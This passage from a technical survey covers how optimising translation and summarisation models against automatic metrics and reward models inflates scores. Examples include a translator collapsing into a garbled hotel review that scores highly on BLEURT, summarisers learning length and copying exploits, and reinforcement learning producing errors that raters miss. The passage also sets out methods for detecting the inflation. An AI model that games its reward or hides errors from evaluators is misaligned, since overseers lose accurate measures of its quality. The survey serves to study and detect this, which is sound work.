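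Only one person rated each translation, and all the candidates came from one model. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came largely from better fluency and style, which modern language models already achieve without such selection.

An earlier experiment in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) fits this explanation. It compared ordinary decoding with several kinds of selection on two large translation systems and two small ones, and people rated the translations from 1 to 5. The table shows one large system (English to Russian) and one small one (English to French).

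| How the translation was chosen | COMET, Russian | Human rating, Russian | COMET, French | Human rating, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.536 | 3.62 | 0.481 | 3.92 |
| Best-of-200 by COMET-QE | 0.621 | 3.25 | 0.555 | 3.63 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.624 | 3.66 | 0.613 | 4.05 |
| Several metrics, weighted to raise COMET | 0.644 | 3.65 | 0.639 | 4.05 |

COMET-QE is a version of COMET that works without a reference. Choosing translations by their COMET-QE scores raised COMET for all four systems but lowered their human ratings, in one case by only 0.01. Raters who marked individual errors in the Russian translations found 80 critical errors with this method and 49 with ordinary decoding. MBR with COMET, however, significantly improved the translations of both small systems. For the large systems, it raised COMET but had no clear effect on the ratings. A similar gain in COMET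 could therefore accompany better, unchanged or worse translations, depending on the selection method and the quality of the original system.

### How the distortion spreads to other metrics

Pombal and colleagues, who defined metric interference, studied what happens to individual translations in their translation experiments. For MBR decoding, they used a smaller version of Tower with 7 billion parameters and generated 20 candidates per text. The average scores below are for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest. BLEURT is another learned metric, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

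| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by more than a point but lowered chrF by 3.5 points. According to earlier research, when two ordinary systems differ by this much in COMET, people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. The drop in chrF alone does not show that the translations are worse, because chrF, like ROUGE, penalises good paraphrases.

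To see how the metrics normally disagree, Pombal and colleagues compared the switch to MBR decoding with a switch from the 7-billion-parameter Tower to one with 70 billion, neither of which used a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts after the switch to the larger model, and for about 63% after the switch to MBR decoding. In nearly all the remaining MBR cases, roughly a third of texts, COMET went up while chrF went down. Texts whose chrF had not changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. The conflict between the two averages therefore comes from a minority of texts.

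MBR decoding with BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on COMET scores. The two metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, so selecting for one tends to select for the other. LLM judges also gave higher scores to translations they had been used to select. In Chinese to English translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

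Filtering the training data distorted the scores less. The researchers trained a small language model on 80,000 examples, chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. Each of these metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics, including chrF, gave higher scores to filtering than to random choice, and filtering with CometKiwi improved every score in all four language pairs. Some of that gain is probably real, although nobody rated these translations. The scores do not establish which filter was best.

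The comparison with human scores used English to Chinese translations from WMT24. Pombal and colleagues measured the leads of Tower and GPT-4, the raters' favourite, over four systems that had not used COMET. For a given difference in human score, Tower's lead in COMET tended to be larger than GPT-4's. This agrees with the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence of cause because Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their use of COMET.

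They also asked whether another metric would have judged Tower more accurately. For two systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value from a test of whether people prefer $i$, and $p^m_{ij}$ the p-value from the same test on a metric's scores. The metric's accuracy on that pair is

$$1 - \big|\,p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\,\big|$$

so it loses points for being more or less certain than the raters, as well as for choosing the wrong system. Over all pairs that included Tower, COMET averaged 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and chrF 0.596. Against three leading language models only, the figures were 0.678, 0.652 and 0.456. Neither alternative did better than the metric that Tower had used. A later section describes the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose.

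### Training until the translations collapse

Selection can only return something that the translator has already written. Training has no such limit, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found much worse failures when they trained translators directly on metrics. Their method, minimum risk training, has the system write several translations $\hat{y}$ of each source text $x$, and reduces the expected loss

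$$\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y}\mid x)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how badly the metric scores $\hat{y}$ against the reference $y$.

Training an English-to-German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its score on BLEU, a word-overlap metric similar to ROUGE, to zero. The system had begun to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review that praised the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". The system probably found this text easily because the translation training data contained many hotel reviews. Training on BARTScore, a metric based on the probability that a language model assigns to a text, led a German-to-English system to output "Mallorca!" over and over.

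The outcome depended on the metric and the language pair. Training on BLEURT caused no collapse in translation into English, where the other metrics changed steadily and several improved. COMET was also more robust. Training on it lowered BLEU by 15% in English to German but raised most of the other learned metrics.

Yan and colleagues took the hotel-review system from the point in training where BLEURT was highest, so a developer who tracked only BLEURT would have chosen it. Almost any other metric would have revealed the failure. The subtler errors that Kovacs and colleagues found are harder to detect because related metrics tend to miss them too.

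### How WMT treated optimised systems in 2025 and 2026

WMT allows systems that optimise for metrics. In 2024, even the category with the strictest limits on data and models allowed any public metric that WMT had previously tested. For 2025, the organisers published CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data to help entrants filter it. They also used a larger version of CometKiwi in AutoRank. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 teams used MBR decoding.

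The organisers responded mainly by treating the automatic ranking with more caution. They warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that the scores might favour systems that used metrics to choose their output, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. They also expanded AutoRank to five metrics for most languages. Two of these were LLM judges, added partly to reduce the advantage of systems that used metrics this way, but some entrants had already used the same judging method as a reward.

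The mismatch returned despite the wider mix. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with the raters. The organisers list preference tuning among its methods, but not MBR decoding, and they do not establish which metric, if any, caused the mismatch. The system was still strong for its size, and was in the winning group for 10 language pairs among entries limited to 20 billion parameters.

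Metrics also influence which systems people rate. In 2025, WMT used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems for each language pair, with some places reserved for smaller open ones. The AutoRank ranking remained the official result for systems that weren't chosen. People may therefore never rate a good system that the metrics underrate. WMT uses the human ratings to test metrics, so those tests would miss this kind of error.

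WMT (2026) again specified that people would evaluate the translation systems. According to its instructions for entrants, the parallel competition for metrics uses data from the same task, plus challenge sets aimed at particular weaknesses. Any translation system optimised for a metric can therefore be part of the data used to test that metric.

### What carries over to summaries

MBR decoding and best-of-N selection work in the same way for summaries as for translations, so the metric used for selection is likely to overstate the improvement, as are other metrics that make similar errors. It is harder to predict from translation how much they will overstate it, because summarising leaves more room for choice.

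A translation has to convey everything in the source, so two good translations should have the same content, whereas two good summaries can include different facts. MBR decoding favours content that most candidates share, and may reject the only summary that mentions an important point. Raters can mark a mistranslated word as an error, but may reasonably disagree about whether a summary should have mentioned a fact. A gain or loss in quality is therefore harder to establish for summaries, even with human ratings.

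The main translation metrics are also unusually alike. Many were trained on similar human ratings, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model behaved more similarly in training. Summarisation metrics are more varied, with some based on word overlap and others on entailment or question answering, so a held-out metric may be more useful there. Roit and colleagues, for example, confirmed the gain from an entailment reward with both a question-answering metric and human readers. But this advantage is smaller when the metrics use the same references, as the comparison of GPT-3 with BRIO showed, or when they are closely related LLM judges.

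Pombal and colleagues note that other tasks have too little human evaluation data to repeat their analysis. WMT has begun to include summaries. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, by Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, describes a benchmark in 30 languages that includes summarising a text in a different language. Such a competition could provide evidence like that from translation only if people rated the summaries and entrants disclosed which metrics they had used.

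## Methods for separating optimisation effects from real quality

A team that trains a summariser on a metric and sees the score rise needs to know how much of the rise reflects better summaries. Human ratings are the most direct way to find out. Researchers have also tried several cheaper checks, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Held-out metrics and shared errors

The usual check is to score the optimised summaries with a held-out metric. The noise model from the section on theory gives a sense of how much it matters whether that metric shares the target metric's errors. Let the target metric be $M = Q + E$ and the held-out metric $H = Q + F$, where $Q$ is true quality, both errors have variance 1, and the errors correlate with each other at $r$. Among summaries with a target score of $m$, the average held-out score is

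$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{1+r}{2}$$

In that model, best-of-16 selection raises $M$ by 2.5, true quality by 1.25, and the held-out metric $H$ by $1.25(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the errors of $M$ and $H$. If the errors are independent, $H$ rises by the true gain. If they correlate at 0.5, $H$ rises by 1.9, which overstates the gain by half.

The correlation between the two metrics is not enough to determine $r$. In this example they correlate at 0.75 when $r$ is 0.5, but two more accurate metrics with independent errors of variance one third would also correlate at 0.75. Telling these two cases apart requires human ratings.

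In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how similar two metrics can be before one stops being a useful check on the other. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained each copy five times on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, producing 25 reward models at each of three sizes. These models were almost equally good on ordinary summaries. At the largest size, they agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

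The differences appeared under optimisation, when one reward model chose the best of several summaries. The other models gave its choices lower scores than it did, and those from a different pretrained copy gave the lowest. Two models from different copies disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. A held-out model that shares its pretraining with the target will therefore tend to overstate the gain, even if the two score equally well on an ordinary test.

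Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the final summaries with both a larger T5 model trained on the same human preferences and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. Over-optimisation was more visible with PaLM 2 as the judge, because the trained system won a smaller share of comparisons as training moved it further from its starting point. A larger model trained on the same ratings is therefore a weak check. PaLM 2 may be a better one, but it also makes errors, and the main results did not include human judgements of the optimised summaries.

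### Averaging several metrics

Another approach is to optimise for several metrics at once, as Kovacs and colleagues did when choosing translations. Suppose $K$ metrics each have an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors correlates at $r$. Their average then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

Averaging five metrics with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2. The share of the selection gain that reflects real quality then rises from 50% to 83%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 and the real share is 63%. At that correlation, adding more metrics cannot raise the share above 67%.

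Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 model to compare summaries of Reddit posts chosen by reward models with those of the starting system. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons. Choosing by the average score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when all five came from the same pretrained copy, and to 90% when they came from different copies. Under reinforcement learning, averaging across different copies also reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

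The remaining failures came from errors that all the models shared. In the human preference data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning against the average score doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest string of characters they shared with the post. On XSum, where the reward came from entailment classifiers like the one Roit and colleagues used, training against any of the classifiers led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and averaging their scores made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that differences between such models' scores are useful in borderline cases, but that the scores may all be wrong in the same way for text far from the training data.

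Training five models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes alternatives that take less, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared model or averaging the weights of separately trained reward models. But sharing a pretrained model made the averages less effective in these experiments, so these alternatives may lead to more shared errors.

### Correcting the score statistically

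Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the interfering metric's score instead of replacing it. Their method, MINTADJUST, begins with translations from a system that did not use the metric. The researchers score these translations with the interfering metric, COMET in their case, and with four others. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learns to predict the COMET score $\hat q_{\text{int}}$ from the other four:

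$$\hat q_{\text{int}} \approx f(\hat q_1,\hat q_2,\hat q_3,\hat q_4)$$

For the optimised system, the method computes only the four other scores and uses the prediction of $f$ in place of the real COMET score. It needs no human ratings, but its user has to know which metric interfered.

MINTADJUST assumes that optimisation has distorted the other metrics less than the target metric. It also discards any real improvement that only the target metric can detect, so the difference between the raw and corrected scores can include real improvement as well as inflation.

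The size of a corrected gain is hard to interpret as well. In the noise model, suppose that the correction uses $K$ other metrics with independent errors of variance 1. After best-of-16 selection, the corrected score rises by

$$1.25 \times \frac{K}{K+1}$$

With four metrics, the corrected gain is 1.0, which is closer to the true gain of 1.25 than the raw 2.5 is. It is still too low because predictions from noisy inputs are pulled towards the average. Pombal and colleagues apply the correction to every system they compare. In this model, that shrinks all the differences alike, so it preserves the ranking but not the size of the gaps.

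The method was tested on Tower, the WMT24 translation system that chose its output with COMET. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for systems and, for individual translations, the share of pairs ranked in the right order. "Strong" covers only comparisons with three leading language models.

| Score | Systems, all | Systems, strong | Translations, all | Translations, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
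| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 | 0.4955 | 0.4458 |
| Rescaled average of the four others | 0.8190 | 0.6757 | 0.4978 | 0.4509 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 | 0.4956 | 0.4551 |

The correction made almost no difference over all systems and helped slightly among strong ones. For individual translations, a simple average of the other metrics did about as well. (These figures are below 0.5 partly because, when raters gave two translations the same score, the metric had to give them exactly equal scores too.)

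The improvement was larger when MINTADJUST used only metrics that compare with a reference and was trained on translations from all the other systems, which raised accuracy over all systems to 0.8656. The rescaled average of the same metrics reached 0.8457, so roughly half of that improvement came from choosing better metrics. The 0.8656 is also the best result from 18 versions of MINTADJUST tried on the same test data, so it is probably somewhat inflated, for the same reason that the score of a best-of-N winner is. The test included only one optimised system, and whether the method works for summaries is still unknown.

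### Training with an uninformative reward

Some of the rise in a score may have nothing to do with what the metric rewards. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translator with BLEU, a word-overlap metric, as its reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training but gave every output a reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72.

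Choshen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in BLEU to a side effect of reinforcement learning. The translation model mostly samples words that already have high probability, and a positive reward raises their probability further. This concentrates the output on the most probable words, which can improve BLEU even if the reward contains no information about which translations are good.

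Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got a different result. When they continued training a translation model on the data it had already learned from, a constant reward moved BLEU from 34.12 to 34.13, and the best informative reward moved it to 34.68. When they adapted a model to an unfamiliar kind of text, the best informative reward raised BLEU from 20.35 to 27.08, while a constant reward added only about 0.1 points, even after they lowered the learning rate to suit it. They suggest that the constant reward did well in the earlier experiment because there was little left to learn. A team therefore needs to run this control on its own summariser and tune it as carefully as the real training.

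Both experiments also used BLEU as the final measure, so they show where a gain in score came from but not whether the translations improved.

One control for the self-critical training of Paulus and colleagues is to shuffle the rewards, so that each summary receives the reward difference computed for another article. This keeps the size and spread of the rewards but breaks their link with the summary. A constant reward would not work, because the training uses the difference between two rewards, which would always be zero. For best-of-N selection, the equivalent of shuffling is to pick a candidate at random.

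Length needs a separate control. Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing a summariser with a baseline of the same length. One way to do this for an optimised summariser is to sample several summaries from its unoptimised version and keep the one closest in length to the optimised summary. If that summary achieves most of the gain in score, length is the likely explanation. People should rate it too, since a longer summary may really be better. The control fails if optimisation has doubled the length, as in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, because the unoptimised version may never produce anything that long.

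### Metrics that should fail

Controls can also reveal faults in the meta-evaluation of a metric. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, which lack the information needed to judge a translation. Like many learned metrics, the sentinels were trained on human ratings, but one received only the source text, another only the reference and a third only the translation. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so a sound test should rank it at the bottom.

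In the WMT23 test for Chinese to English, the source-only model came fourth, ahead of COMET and an LLM judge based on GPT-4, when the correlation was computed over all translations together. It could do this by learning which texts are hard to translate, such as those that are long or full of names. When the researchers computed the correlation separately for each source text and then averaged the results, the source-only model came last and the LLM judge rose from seventh to joint first.

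Real metrics may rely on the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble was one of the best metrics in the test, and its scores correlated at 0.75 with the source-only model's scores and at 0.65 with human ratings. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although raters considered many of them perfect or nearly perfect. The correlation between the two models does not prove that they share the shortcut, because they also have similar designs and training data.

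Summary-level correlation avoids this fault because it only compares summaries of the same article, but it is harder to prevent a model that sees only the summary from ranking well. In translation, a model that saw only the translation still ranked alongside BLEU after Perrella and colleagues grouped the translations by source. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares four ways of measuring agreement on WMT data, and a translation-only model ranks between 6th and 16th depending on which one is used.

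A summary-only model, which scores summaries without seeing the article, could also help to explain a gain from optimisation. If training against an entailment metric raises this model's scores too, some of the gain must come from features of the text alone, such as fluency, length or a stock phrase. Better fluency is a real improvement, so this doesn't prove that the metric's score is inflated, but it shows raters what to look for.

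Tied ratings are a further difficulty, especially when the summaries are all good and raters give many of them the same mark. For WMT23, the organisers counted a pair as correct if the metric and the raters agreed on the order or agreed on a tie. For each metric, they chose how close two scores had to be to count as tied, so as to maximise its accuracy on the test data. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random noise to the scores of the GPT-4 judge, which gives only a limited set of values. The noise contained no information, but it raised the judge's accuracy when human ties were rare. In a version of the data with no human ties, the noisy judge would have ranked second and the original second to last. A judge that marks from 1 to 5 has the same disadvantage, so anyone comparing its agreement with raters before and after optimisation should treat ties the same way both times.

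### What human raters can miss

All these methods are meant to approximate human ratings, but training on human ratings can distort them too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on 60,000 human labels, then had people compare the output with the reference summaries under the same instructions as in training. People preferred the trained summariser's output for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of CNN/Daily Mail articles.

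The summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. They could quickly confirm that a copied sentence was accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers who wanted to work fast had mainly checked for copying.

The labelers may still have been partly right. In a small check by the researchers, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from this system were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a system trained by imitation. The CNN/Daily Mail references also have known faults, so preferring copied sentences to them isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment can't show whether the labelers were right, because the training labels and the evaluation followed the same instructions. This is a human version of metric interference, so the final test should likewise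 use different raters and different questions.

Gehrmann cites a more worrying finding by Wen and colleagues, that reinforcement learning may produce errors which people find harder to detect. If so, raters could report fewer errors even though the summaries contain more. One safeguard is to plant known errors in summaries from both versions and measure how many the raters catch. Suppose they find errors in 10% of the original summaries and 8% of the optimised ones, but catch 80% of the planted errors in the first group and only 50% in the second. Ignoring false alarms, the estimated true rates are

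$$\frac{0.10}{0.80} = 12.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.08}{0.50} = 16\%$$

so the optimised summaries are probably worse. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a summariser makes by itself, in which case both estimates are too low.

The question that annotators are asked also affects their judgements. Ziegler and colleagues found it difficult to label consistently when every summary had a different fault. They suggest asking people to describe a problem or propose a correction instead of choosing the best summary. The fact counts used to evaluate BRIO also avoid this difficulty.

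Ratings at a single strength of optimisation leave it unclear whether quality is still improving. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-N selection, quality rises and then falls, so the same gain can occur at two different strengths. A team that measures a modest improvement therefore needs ratings at two or three more strengths to find out whether quality is rising or falling.

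### Keeping rewards and metrics apart

Gehrmann argues that developers of metrics and developers of reward models should learn from each other's methods but keep metrics and reward models separate. The evidence for sharing methods includes a test on difficult pairs of translations, where a small metric from 2022 chose the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o did better on translations into English. The reasons for keeping metrics and reward models separate are Goodhart's law and the danger that a few benchmarks will determine what everyone optimises.

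Developing an evaluation metric separately from the training reward does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models, so a metric can influence a summariser even if nobody uses it directly as a reward. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that two teams working from the same pretrained model and the same ratings would end up with overlapping errors. A public metric is difficult to keep out of training, so Gehrmann's advice to replace metrics as better ones appear may be more practical than permanently dividing them into training and evaluation metrics.

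Kasai and colleagues proposed a leaderboard that ranks both metrics and text generators. On an ordinary leaderboard the metric is fixed, so developers can spend years tuning their systems to it. On the proposed leaderboard, metrics are ranked by how well they agree with human ratings of the current systems, so a metric that developers have learned to exploit should fall in rank. This requires a steady supply of new human ratings. A fall in rank also wouldn't prove that anyone had exploited the metric, since range restriction can lower its agreement with human ratings too.

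### A protocol for one summariser

The methods are more informative in combination. Suppose a team has a news summariser trained by imitation and wants to improve it by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge that marks summaries from 0 to 100 as the reward. The team sets aside 300 articles that it never uses for training or tuning, and produces these versions of each summary:

| Version | How the team makes it | What it helps to identify |
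|---|---|---|
| Start | Two random summaries from the original summariser | The baseline |
| Shuffled | The same training, with rewards swapped between articles | Side effects of training |
| Weak, medium, strong | The real reward, with a progressively looser penalty for moving away from the start | How the effect changes with more optimisation |
| Best-of-16 | The judge's choice from 16 summaries by the original summariser | The effect of selection without new behaviour |
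| Length-matched | Of those 16, the one closest in length to the strong version's summary | The effect of length |

Raters who supplied none of the training labels read each article and rate the summaries from 1 to 5 for overall quality, without knowing which version produced them. A smaller group gets more time to check every claim against the article and correct any errors, including some the team planted. For each summary, the team also records its length, the amount of copied text, and two scores, one from a held-out entailment metric built on a different pretrained model and one from a model given only the summary.

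To put the human ratings and the judge's scores on one scale, the team compares the two random Start summaries of each article. It estimates how many points the judge's score typically rises when the human rating rises by 1, and calls this number $b$. Random noise in the ratings makes the estimate too small, so the team divides it by the reliability of the ratings, which it can estimate by having people rate some summaries twice. If $\Delta M$ is the gain in the judge's score over Start and $\Delta H$ the gain in the human rating, then

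$$\text{inflation} = \Delta M - b\,\Delta H$$

Here are four possible results with $b = 20$. The figures are invented.

| Gain in judge's score | Gain in human rating | Gain in score that quality explains | Inflation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | Real gain |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | Real gain and inflation |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Inflation only |
| 16 | −0.3 | −6 | 22 | Inflation and damage |

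If the weak version gives the second result and the strong version the fourth, the team has over-optimised and should stop somewhere in between. If the shuffled version also gains 4 points, a similar amount of the real version's gain may be a side effect of training. The held-out metric should rise along with the human ratings. If only the metric rises, it probably shares some of the judge's errors.

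The sample size limits how well the team can distinguish these cases. If the difference in human rating between two versions has a standard deviation of 1.2 across articles, the 95% margin of error with 300 articles is about 0.14 points. That is small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.2 from zero, but it leaves a margin of nearly 3 points on the inflation, before allowing for uncertainty in $b$. With 100 articles, the margin on the rating would be 0.24, and the team could not tell the second and third results apart.

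The best-of-16 summaries help to identify the kind of error behind any inflation. The team compares them with summaries from the trained versions that received the same score from the judge. In the noise model, a summary with score $m$ has an expected quality of $m/2$, whether or not it was selected by score. If the summariser has learned in training to use a stock phrase that adds 2.5 points, its expected quality at the same score is $(m-2.5)/2$, which is 1.25 lower. Clearly lower human ratings for the trained versions at equal scores point to a learned exploit, whereas equal ratings suggest that the inflation comes only from selecting summaries whose scores were too high by chance. The comparison is possible only where the two groups' scores overlap, which may exclude much of the strong version's output.

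The team needs a separate calculation to find out whether optimisation has changed the judge's agreement with people. This requires ratings of summaries of the same 300 articles from, say, eight other systems that never used the judge. The team computes the system-level tau once with the Start version as the ninth system and once with the strong version in its place. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and only 8 of them involve the team's summariser. If the strong version's inflated score puts it above two systems that people like better, and all the other pairs are in the right order, tau falls from 1 to 0.89. Each reversed pair changes tau by about 0.06, so the team should resample the articles to see whether the change is larger than chance would produce.
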